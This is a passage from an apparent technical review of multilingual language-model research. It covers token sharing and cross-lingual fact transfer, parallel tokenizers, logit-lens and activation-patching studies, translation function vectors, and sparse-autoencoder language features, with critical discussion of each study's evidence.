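This is a serious problem for anyone who infers shared meaning from similar geometry. English and Spanish embeddings may be arranged similarly simply because people write about bread and milk in similar ways in both languages. Fitting a good map between them isn't enough either, because the map may exist only in the researcher's analysis and not in the model. A better test is whether translation pairs are closer together than random pairs without a map. Even this doesn't show that the model uses the match, so Gaber and colleagues also needed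 the invented facts.

The model with identical starting embeddings is harder to interpret. Gaber and colleagues conclude that training drives the matching tokens apart. But those tokens still had a similarity of 0.94 at the end of training, so at least the reasonably common ones that the analysis covers hadn't drifted far. Howe and Wingate also started copies with identical embeddings, and their models predicted text as well as a model with one copy. Their learning rate was much lower, which may have limited the drift. Predicting ordinary text is also a different test from recalling a rare fact, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

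### Arabic and Russian in English tokens

Real languages with separate scripts scored almost as low as the English copies. English and Arabic scored 0.9%, and English and Russian scored 1.9%. At 7 billion parameters, English and Arabic scored 5.9%.

Gaber and colleagues then replaced each Arabic word with an English translation, a method they call word-wise translation. The word order and grammar remain Arabic, so one of their sentences becomes "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The procedure works as follows:

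1. Collect the different words in seven million Arabic documents, about 11 million in all.
2. Have a language model translate each word into English on its own, without context.
3. If several Arabic words have the same translation, add numbers to tell them apart, such as "dog" and "dog1".
4. Respell any word that isn't in the dictionary in Latin letters, one character at a time.
5. Train on English text and the rewritten Arabic text, using one set of tokens.

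The numbers in step 3 let a program turn the model's output back into Arabic script. They also lengthen the text and, together with other differences in how the tokenizer splits the words, increase the average Arabic document from 709 tokens to 921. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so the new model trained on about 23% fewer Arabic documents.

To test whether the meanings mattered, Gaber and colleagues also shared tokens without matching them. In one version, they shuffled the dictionary, so that the Arabic word for "bread" might become "river" every time. In another, they respelled all the Arabic words in Latin letters without translating any. They also trained a model on two copies of English that used the same token numbers for different words. These are the scores for all of them at 360 million parameters:

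| Languages | Tokens | CL_eq |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | separate scripts | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | translated word by word | 12.6% |
| English and Arabic | shuffled dictionary | 3.0% |
| English and Arabic | respelled in Latin letters | −0.3% |
| English and Russian | separate scripts | 1.9% |
| English and Russian | translated word by word | 23.3% |
| English and Russian | shuffled dictionary | 3.6% |
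| Two copies of English | same numbers, different words | −2.6% |

In the last row, the two languages share all their tokens, but no token means the same thing in both. This is an extreme version of the code that meant bread in English and milk in Spanish.

### How well the argument holds

The argument has five premises:

1. Two languages that differ only in their token numbers share practically no facts.
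2. Facts cross between them when enough of their embeddings or tokens are shared.
3. English shares few facts with Arabic or Russian, whose tokens are mostly separate from its own.
4. More facts cross when Arabic and Russian words have the tokens of their English translations.
5. This doesn't happen when the shared tokens have unrelated meanings.

Gaber and colleagues conclude that separate tokens are a fundamental barrier to sharing knowledge, and that only shared tokens with matching meanings remove it.

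The first two premises are well supported, but they don't show that shared tokens are necessary. When 60% of documents mixed words from both copies of English, the score was 71.8%, although the copies still had no tokens in common. Text that mixes the languages can evidently replace shared tokens, at least when the languages are identical. For English and Arabic, none of the nine mixtures tested scored above 2.2%. Adding a training objective that pulled the hidden states of translated passages together didn't raise the score above 2.5% either.

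The fourth premise has the largest gap. If separate tokens were the only barrier, translating word by word should bring the score close to 100%, as full sharing does for the two English copies. The score reaches only 12.6% for Arabic and 23.3% for Russian, so other barriers must account for most of the shortfall. These low scores don't refute the argument, because removing one of several barriers may have little effect even if that barrier is important. But they also don't show that separate tokens are the main barrier between real languages.

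Results with partial sharing suggest the same. Tying half of each embedding gave 82.7% for the English copies but 1.7% for English and translated Arabic. Sharing a particular 8% of the vocabulary gave 51.7% for the English copies and 1.6% for English and Arabic.

Some of the gap may come from the translation. A dictionary without context picks the wrong sense of many words, and the added numbers separate words that English doesn't distinguish. Invented names may also be a problem. If an Arabic text spells the podcast Neltis as نيلتيس, respelling it in Latin letters gives "nyltys", which the model has to connect with "Neltis". However, the score was even lower, at 8.7%, on a second set of facts about people with common names, which the dictionary probably covers. That set was noisier, but it gives no sign that names are the main obstacle.

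The Arabic training text is a machine translation of English web pages. Its sentences may resemble English more than ordinary Arabic does, which would make word-by-word translation look more effective. The Russian text comes from original Russian pages, and the gain was larger there, so the effect doesn't depend on machine-translated text.

Every experiment used two languages, and one was always English. Adding languages would make even more words share the same English tokens. "Dog" might need numbers for Arabic, Russian and Turkish forms, and it is unclear when the meanings would start to interfere. Howe and Wingate found that sharing tokens can hurt even within English. They trained small models on the same invented facts in two formats, biographies and question-and-answer pairs. The model completed 51.5% of the facts in the biographies when the formats had separate tokens, compared with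 18.8% when the formats shared tokens. They attribute this gap to competition for the model's limited capacity.

### Noise, and the choice of formula

The scores are also less precise than they look. For English and ordinary Arabic, the 95% confidence interval runs from −5.5% to 7.4%. Because that range includes zero, Gaber and colleagues' description of the gain as "14 times the baseline" means little. The difference between the two models on the same facts is more reliable, at 11.7 points with an interval from 7.5 to 16.1. The advantage over the shuffled dictionary is also clear, at 9.6 points with an interval from 4.5 to 14.7.

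These intervals cover only the variation that comes from the choice of facts. Each setting had one training run, so the intervals don't show how much a score would vary between runs. Gaber and colleagues warn against interpreting differences of a few points. The main gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because the results were similar in two language pairs and at two model sizes.

A more fundamental problem is that accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line. It rises quickly over the first few hundred exposures and then levels off. Gaber and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve:

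accuracy = a log(N_A + w N_B + 1) + b

The value w is the number of exposures in the language of the questions that one exposure in the other language is worth, and the score is 100 × w. This formula fits the data better, but the scores are much lower:

| Model, 360 million parameters | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, separate scripts | 0.9% | 0.15% |
| English and Arabic, translated word by word | 12.6% | 0.49% |
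| Two copies of English, identical start | 78.6% | 45.1% |
| Two copies of English, 99.9% tied | 99.0% | 87.7% |

Based on the curve, 1,000 exposures in the other language raise accuracy about as much as five in the language of the questions, even after word-by-word translation. The two formulas differ so much because the first few exposures in the language of the questions raise accuracy steeply.

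Gaber and colleagues prefer the straight line because the three values in the curve can compensate for one another, which makes w hard to determine. This is a reasonable concern, and these four models rank the same either way. But with the straight line, 12.6% is closer to a comparison of the total accuracy gained over the range they tested. It shouldn't be read as "one Arabic exposure is worth an eighth of an English one".

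### Why skills can cross when facts don't

Kallini and colleagues found that sharing any tokens helped their models carry a skill from English to another language, even when the only tokens shared were the half whose meanings were less similar across the two languages. In both this study and the one with the shuffled dictionary, completely separate tokens allowed little transfer, whether of skills or facts. The results differ only for shared tokens with mismatched meanings, which hardly helped in the shuffled dictionary.

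One reason is that Kallini and colleagues tested a much milder mismatch. Many tokens in their dissimilar group probably still had related uses, whereas the shuffled dictionary and the renumbered copy of English removed almost all such connections.

The tests also require different things. To recognise that "nobody is eating" contradicts "a man is eating bread", a model needs common words and a general idea of contradiction. Those words appear many thousands of times in its training data in both languages, so even a rough correspondence between the languages may be enough. To answer a question about Arqous, the model must connect a rare name and one particular property with training texts in the other language.

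General language ability can improve without facts transferring between languages. When Gaber and colleagues added Arabic text to an English model's training data, its perplexity on English fell from 20.5 to 19.5. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model equally unsure, so lower is better.) But the bilingual model's fact score was only 0.9%.

The amount of sharing needed may differ too. In Kallini and colleagues' experiment with Arabic and English, the similar tokens made up only 10% of the Arabic text and 20% of the English text, but sharing them raised the XNLI score from 33% to 61%. When Gaber and colleagues shared tokens covering 11% of the text in the two copies of English, the fact score stayed at about zero. The models and languages differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. Testing the same models on both XNLI and invented facts would be much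 better.

### Translations with the same number by construction

*Parallel Tokenizers* gives words and their translations the same token number while leaving the text in its original language. It starts from an English vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, of which about 66% are words rather than fragments or numbers. Google Translate translates each of these words into 13 languages, including Javanese, Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. If "eat" is token 800 in the English vocabulary, the Hausa word for "eat" is token 800 in the Hausa vocabulary. The rest of each language's vocabulary comes from text in that language.

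The model also adds a language vector to every token's embedding, so it can distinguish "eat" in Hausa from "eat" in Swahili. On average, 82% of the English words had a usable translation in each language, and 61% of all tokens were aligned. PanLex, an existing collection of bilingual dictionaries, would have covered only 21.5%.

The study trained one model with these vocabularies and one with an ordinary shared tokenizer, then tested them on three kinds of classification. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. In the last two columns, the models had training examples for the task in other languages but none in the language of the test:

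| Test | Ordinary, all examples | Parallel, all examples | Ordinary, other languages only | Parallel, other languages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 76.1 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| Hate speech | 69.6 | 69.8 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Emotion, Ethiopian languages | 55.0 | 57.0 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| Emotion, other collection | 48.3 | 49.7 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The gains were small when there were examples in every language. They were larger in two of the four tests without such examples, where the model depends more on other languages. The parallel vocabularies also helped the model match sentences with their translations, but it still chose the wrong sentence 74% of the time, compared with 84% for the ordinary model.

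These results fit the idea that shared tokens with matching meanings help, but the models differ in other ways. The parallel vocabularies need fewer tokens per word (1.57 on average, compared with 1.89), and the two models used different learning rates. The study didn't separate the effect of the language vectors from that of the shared numbers. When both models started from mBERT instead of random values, their classification scores were about the same.

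This method avoids some false friends. *Burro* means "donkey" in Spanish and "butter" in Italian, and an ordinary shared tokenizer may use the same token for both. If Spanish and Italian had parallel vocabularies, Spanish *burro* would share a number with "donkey" and Italian *burro* with "butter".

But dictionary translation can also create new mismatches. Fluent speakers checked 100 translations in each of three languages and found 76% correct in Minangkabau, 84% in Javanese and 89% in Sundanese. Every language is matched through English, so an error in either of two languages can mismatch their words. If errors in Javanese and Sundanese were independent, both translations of an English word would be right only about 75% of the time.

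Some translations were malformed or several words long, and the study tried to repair or remove them. A wrong translation that looks like a normal word is harder to catch. An ambiguous English word such as "bank" causes problems even when every translation is defensible, because one language may get the word for a financial institution and another the word for a riverbank. The two words would then have the same number in every sentence, and the model would have to distinguish them using the language vector and the context.

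## Hidden layers read through tokens and through learned features

A model's layers use context to separate the meanings of a token, but the resulting hidden states have no spelling or vocabulary entry. Researchers label them by checking which output tokens they resemble or by learning a dictionary of features from them.

### The logit lens

A model that writes text has an output vector for every token. After the last layer, it takes the dot product of the hidden state with each output vector and converts the resulting scores, or logits, into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

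p(t | h) = exp(o_t · h) / Σ_t′ exp(o_t′ · h)

Here h is the hidden state, o_t is the output vector of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In practice, the program first rescales h the same way the model does before its output step.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, give the example of a Chinese text that begins 这篇论文太难 ("this paper is so hard to"), where the next word could be 写 ("write"). Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, the first for meaning and the second for language. The output vectors are (2, 1) for "write", (2, −1) for 写 and (0, 1) for "bread". With invented hidden states, the lens might give these probabilities:

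| Layer | Hidden state | write | 写 | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 0.5) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Last | (1, −1) | 12% | 87% | 2% |

The top token is English in the middle layer and Chinese in the last, although the meaning hasn't changed.

Training adjusts only the last hidden state to fit the output vectors, so readings from earlier layers can be unreliable. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applied the lens while a Llama model continued a French sentence, and found the tokens easier to interpret from the middle layers onward. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, used only the last ten layers for this reason.

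It can also be hard to tell which language a token belongs to. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) points out that "an" is common in English, French and German, and it leaves out words that start with the same token as their English translation. Japanese and Chinese share so many characters that *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) couldn't separate their tokens, so it counted tokens only as English or non-English.

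### English readings of Chinese text

*Do Llamas Work in English?* started a debate about whether models trained mostly on English also work in English internally. When Llama 2 repeated or translated single words in other languages, the lens showed English tokens in the middle layers and tokens in the right language only near the end. Wu and colleagues then tested ordinary text with Llama 2 and Llama 3 (trained mostly on English), Baichuan 2 (mostly Chinese), and BLOOM (a fairly balanced mix).

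They first compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations, without using the lens. In all four models, hidden states were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers.

They then gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese texts. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation had a higher lens probability than chance. After layer 17, the English token had a clearly higher lens probability than the Chinese one until layer 31 of 32.

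To cover the whole vocabulary, Wu and colleagues multiplied each token's lens probability by the probability that the token belongs to a given language, then summed the results. They gave every language equal weight, so this second probability equals the language share from the tracing tables. For example, if the lens gives 60% to a token with an English share of 90% and 40% to a token with an English share of 20%, the reading is 62% English.

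By this measure, both Llama models had mostly English readings in their middle layers when they processed Chinese text. Baichuan 2 had mostly Chinese readings there when it processed English text. BLOOM's middle layers had no clear language, and their closest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. BLOOM's hidden states were still similar for translations of the same text, so languages can share a representation that no token describes.

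Wu and colleagues also tested whether hidden states from English words can steer a model's output in another language. They subtracted the middle-layer hidden states for "Bad" from those for "Good" and added a multiple of the difference at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text. This steered the sentiment of Llama 3's continuation about as well as using the Spanish words *Bueno* and *Malo* or the Chinese words 好 and 坏. The Chinese continuations stayed fluent, with a perplexity of 10.8 to 11.4, compared with 11.1 without steering.

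In a similar test with sums, Wu and colleagues added the difference between the hidden states for the English words "two" and "three". The models normally continue "4=1+" with "3", but at the best setting they wrote "2" and then corrected the sum with "+1" in over 90% of cases.

These interventions show that the models use some of the same directions for different languages, and for words and digits. But they don't show that the directions are English, since the Spanish and Chinese words worked too. Steering English text with Chinese words would be a useful further test, because a language-neutral direction should work both ways.

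### The nearest available label

The main objection to reading the middle layers as English is that the lens can only output existing tokens. Even if a hidden state represents the idea of writing independently of language, some token still has to rank first. In the earlier example, "write" and 写 would tie for such a state, (1, 0). But if the output vector for "write" were (2.4, 1) instead of (2, 1), "write" would get 57% and 写 only 38%. English tokens may well have this advantage in a model trained mostly on English, although the example doesn't prove that they do.

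The strongest evidence for the objection comes from lenses that transform a hidden state, using a map learned from a collection of text, before comparing it with the output vectors. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one such lens on English text and another on Chinese, and applied both to the same hidden states of Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt, while two lenses fitted separately on the same language disagreed for at most 10% of prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, an English and a German lens disagreed for up to 87% of prompts.

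He and colleagues also split the output vectors into parts that several tokens share. The vector for "bug", for instance, has parts related to insects and parts related to software faults. At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same part contributed most to the top token of both the English and the German lens for 81% of prompts. So the two top tokens often shared some meaning even when they were different words.

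This experiment shows that the language of a top token can depend on the measuring tool, so that language is weak evidence about the hidden state. It doesn't show that the plain logit lens's readings are wrong, because that lens has no fitted map.

### Copying hidden states between prompts

A better way to find out what a hidden state contains is to copy it into another run of the model and see what changes. This is activation patching. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it on word translation in Llama 2 7B. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

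| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | *limone* ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 17–31 | *libro* ("book" in Italian) |

The pattern was similar across 200 such pairs of prompts. In the middle range, the copied state changed the language of the answer but not its meaning, so the model must represent language and meaning at least partly separately.

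Dumas and colleagues then averaged the hidden states of one concept across several languages and copied the average into a translation prompt. The model translated the concept better from this average than from a state from a single language. This is evidence against each state being an inseparable mixture of a concept and a language, because the average of such mixtures should be useless. The result held in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B.

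This is good evidence for shared concepts, but it doesn't show whether those concepts are language-neutral or English. If the model first turned every word into its English equivalent, averaging several English-like states would also work. The improvement may also come partly from removing ambiguity, since the translation of a word with two meanings often has only one of them.

Distinctions that English lacks could help decide whether a model relies on English words or on a more neutral representation. German uses *Wand* for the wall of a room and *Mauer* for a free-standing wall, and Spanish has a similar pair, *pared* and *muro*. One could copy the hidden state of *Wand* or *Mauer* into a prompt that asks for Spanish. A model that relied on the English "wall" should often confuse *pared* and *muro*, while one with a more neutral representation could keep them apart.

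Whether multilingual models in general use English as an intermediate space remains unsettled. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites evidence that they do, but also work in which shared representations depended little on the mix of training languages.

### Translation signals that fit several languages

Some useful vectors inside a model don't correspond to words. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, looked for a vector that represents the task of translating. They gave three small models lists of English words with their translations in one language. Then they found which attention heads (parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions) contributed most to the right answer, and added up these heads' average outputs to get a function vector.

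Adding this vector to a hidden state made correct translations more likely, including in languages that had not supplied any examples. For "password", these tokens gained the most probability in Gemma-2-2B:

| Token | Language, as labelled | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *parola* | Italian | 11.2 |
| *parole* | French | 4.8 |
| *contraseña* | Spanish | 2.9 |
| пароль | Russian | 0.7 |

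The French label is doubtful, because *parole* is also the plural of the Italian *parola*, and the usual French term for a password is *mot de passe*. The gains were also very uneven across languages in Llama-3.2-3B, where *contraseña* gained 21.4 points and the Chinese, Japanese and Czech tokens about half a point each. Still, naming the vector after its top token would be misleading, since the vector seems to represent "translate this" more than any one translation.

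The models appear to use many of the same components for different languages. Of the ten most important heads for each translation direction, eight were the same in all directions in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. Removing the vector made translation worse in several languages but changed scores on other tasks by at most one or two points. However, Laiyk and colleagues measured mainly the rank of the correct token, and a token that rises from rank 10,000 to 5,000 is still very unlikely to appear.

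In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied whole sentences and separated choosing the target language from preserving meaning. They corrupted the examples in a prompt by either mixing the target languages or replacing the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language. In both cases, restoring the attention heads' normal outputs made a large difference for only a few heads. Steering about 1% of the heads for language and 1% for meaning made Gemma-3-12B translate without instructions about as well as it did with them. The steering vectors for meaning also worked in other translation directions with little loss.

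The separation isn't complete. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them, was 0.13 for the top 5% of each kind. In a model with 1,024 heads, the two groups of 51 would have about 12 heads in common. Two random groups of that size would share only two or three.

### When language and content take effect

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used patching to find the layer at which language and content each begin to affect the answer. They chose sentences that Gemma-3-4B translated well in one direction and poorly in another, and copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they copied a state from a different sentence in the successful direction. If both states have the same effect, that effect can't come from the sentence's content.

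When the successful direction was into English, the copied states began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. States from the right sentence and the wrong one each raised the translation score by about 8 points at layer 15 and by 28.5 at layer 16. Content began to matter one layer later. On multiple-choice questions about a text, copying the state from the right question gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A state from another question gave only 26%, about chance.

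Other target languages took effect much later, mostly at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. Copying a state switched at most 44% of outputs between Khmer and Chinese, 12% between Swedish and Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian), and 8% between Russian and Ukrainian. The order was the same in two other models:

| Model | English takes effect | Content takes effect | Specific target takes effect |
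|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer interpret this as an English default that comes before content. The early English signal clearly has an effect, so it isn't just a label from the lens. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so they may carry that instruction rather than reflect what was happening in the failing run beforehand. The main evidence for a default is that other languages took effect later.

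The late onset for other languages also seems to conflict with the results of Dumas and colleagues, who could switch the answer from Chinese to Italian before the meaning changed. One likely reason is that they checked only the first token of a one-word answer, while Qian and Scherrer had the model write a whole sentence, so it could keep attending to the unchanged parts of the prompt, including the name of the original target language. The order may therefore depend on the task as well as the model. Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual questions in which the language and the concept entered in the opposite order.

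### Features that add up

A codebook gives each hidden state a single code, even if the state carries information about meaning, language and grammar at the same time. A sparse autoencoder instead describes the state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

ĥ = b + Σ_f a_f d_f

Here ĥ is the reconstructed hidden state, b is a fixed vector, d_f is the direction of feature f, and a_f is its activation, which is zero for most features. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to the original hidden state h while using only a few features at a time.

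Suppose the hidden state for the Spanish *pan* is (3, 2, 0.5), b is zero, and the dictionary has a bread feature (1, 0, 0) and a Spanish feature (0, 1, 0). The reconstruction is 3 times the bread feature plus 2 times the Spanish feature, or (3, 2, 0). A codebook would need separate entries for bread in Spanish and bread in English, or it would lose the distinction between the languages. The sparse autoencoder can use the same bread feature for both. Both methods lose the 0.5 unless another codebook entry or feature covers it.

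Features can also separate senses that share a token. He and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the output vectors into features and tested them on CoarseWSD-20, where a single universal word covered all three senses of "club". Using eight features per sense, they identified the right sense in 90% of cases on average in Qwen3.5-2B, compared with 96% using the whole state.

Tracing works for features too, but it requires recording every active feature at each position and how strongly it activates. A word's share is then the fraction of a feature's active positions where that word occurs. In the other direction, the shares of a word's occurrences that activate each feature no longer add up to 100%, because one occurrence of "bread" can activate dozens of features. The results also depend on whether weak activations count as much as strong ones, so it's better to report shares both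 with and without weighting by activation strength.

### Features for one language

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, looked for features that respond mainly to one of 15 languages. They searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured the fraction of tokens in each language on which it was active, and divided these fractions by their total. The result is again a language share, p_l, and its entropy shows how widely the feature is spread:

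entropy = −Σ_l p_l ln p_l

The entropy is zero if the feature is active in only one language. If it's active on 40% of German tokens and 10% of French ones, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is 0.50. Equal activity in both languages would give 0.69, and equal activity in all 15 would give 2.71.

Andrylie and colleagues added stricter conditions. A feature had to be active on over 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of text samples in some language, and less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 features passed, mostly in the middle and late layers. These conditions exclude features for specific words, since even a feature that perfectly detected the German word for bread would be active too rarely to pass. The 540 therefore undercounts the features that belong to one language, and most of them probably track a language's general form rather than a meaning. Features common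 to at least nine languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

Steering the selected features changed the model's output. Suppressing the features for one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on the others, although English was an exception. Strengthening them could make the model write in the chosen language. In one example, it wrote a Python program containing a German sentence. Stronger steering changed the language more often but also produced more incoherent text.

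Andrylie and colleagues also used the features to identify the language of a text. They counted how often each language's features were active and chose the language with the highest total. This was slightly less accurate than fastText, a standard language identifier, but a person can see which features led to each decision. The method favours languages with more features, and it misclassified a mixed-language text in the study. Accurate language identification is also weak evidence about shared meaning, because a feature could help identify German just by recognising common word endings.

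### Codes fitted to a finished model

A codebook can also describe a model that was built without one. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a codebook on the hidden states of RoBERTa, BERT and two larger models. The codebook assigns one code to each hidden state from a lower layer, and a small network uses the codes to predict the hidden states of a higher layer. Each word gets one code even if it consists of several subword tokens, which makes tracing easier than it was for the universal words.

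The study used film reviews, online comments and news articles, all in English, so it can't show whether languages share codes. Instead, it compared texts with different labels, such as positive and negative reviews. Its label purity is the counterpart of phone purity, computed for each code with these labels in place of speech sounds. To see whether the same word gets different codes under different labels, it used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here on a scale that apparently runs from 0 to 1. These are the results for RoBERTa:

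| Texts | Label purity | Purity by chance | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Online comments | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| News articles | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.82 |

For example, "entertainment" often had code 137 in negative reviews and code 73 in positive ones. But Garg and colleagues had already trained RoBERTa to predict whether a review was negative or positive, so its hidden states would probably separate the two anyway. Rare words can also have a high divergence by chance. A word that occurs once in each kind of review has the maximum divergence if its two codes differ.

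Both measures would work with languages in place of labels. Purity would then be the share of each code that belongs to its most common language. For a false friend such as *brand*, a high divergence between Dutch and English would suggest that the codes separate its two meanings. For translations such as "bread" and *pan*, one would hope for a low divergence between the codes of the two words.

### From a feature's label to its role

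A list of typical words or sentences can suggest a plausible name for a feature or code, but the name may not describe what the feature or code does in the model, partly because labels usually come from the examples with the strongest activations. Andrylie and colleagues had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict where the feature would be active. The second model's predictions of activity were right 85% of the time, but it missed 36% of the active examples. One feature selected as specific to Japanese was strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words, so its top examples alone would be misleading. A fair test of a label uses random examples from every activation level and every language, including places where the feature is inactive.

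A label also can't describe the part of a vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In the *pan* example, the reconstruction error is 0.5 and the original vector's length is about 3.6, so the reconstruction fidelity is 1 − 0.5/3.6, or 86%. Qian and Scherrer measured a fidelity of 90% to 96% for hidden states in Gemma, 45% to 73% in Qwen and only 26% to 55% in Llama. A language signal missing from Llama's features might therefore be in the reconstruction error.

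Even a small reconstruction error can change a model's output. When He and colleagues replaced all the output vectors of Gemma-4-E2B with reconstructions that captured most of the variation between the vectors, the model's top token stayed the same in only 33% of cases. The right test is therefore to run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original and compare the answers, much as Liu and Niehues did with their translation codes.

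A feature can be active without affecting the output. The usual test is to remove or strengthen it, with suitable controls. Garg and colleagues removed the direction of the code for the most important word in each text and compared the effect with that of removing the direction of another code in use. Removing the first had a larger effect in eight of nine settings. In RoBERTa, it lowered accuracy on film reviews from about 87% to 6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the removal reversed most of the answers rather than just erasing information about them. However, the answers came from a separate classifier that they had trained on the hidden states, so the test doesn't show that the model itself uses the code.

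Qian and Scherrer changed individual features inside the model and observed its output. Copying whole hidden states switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English, but changing three to seven features that they had linked to the languages left the rate at its normal 0% to 5%. This failure is meaningful because copying the whole state shows that a change at that position can switch the language. Changing features for closely related languages, such as Swedish and Nynorsk, also failed, but copying the whole state switched only 6% to 7% of those outputs. The model may choose between these languages using information at other positions, which would also help explain why Andrylie and colleagues had more success when they changed many features throughout the text and in every layer.
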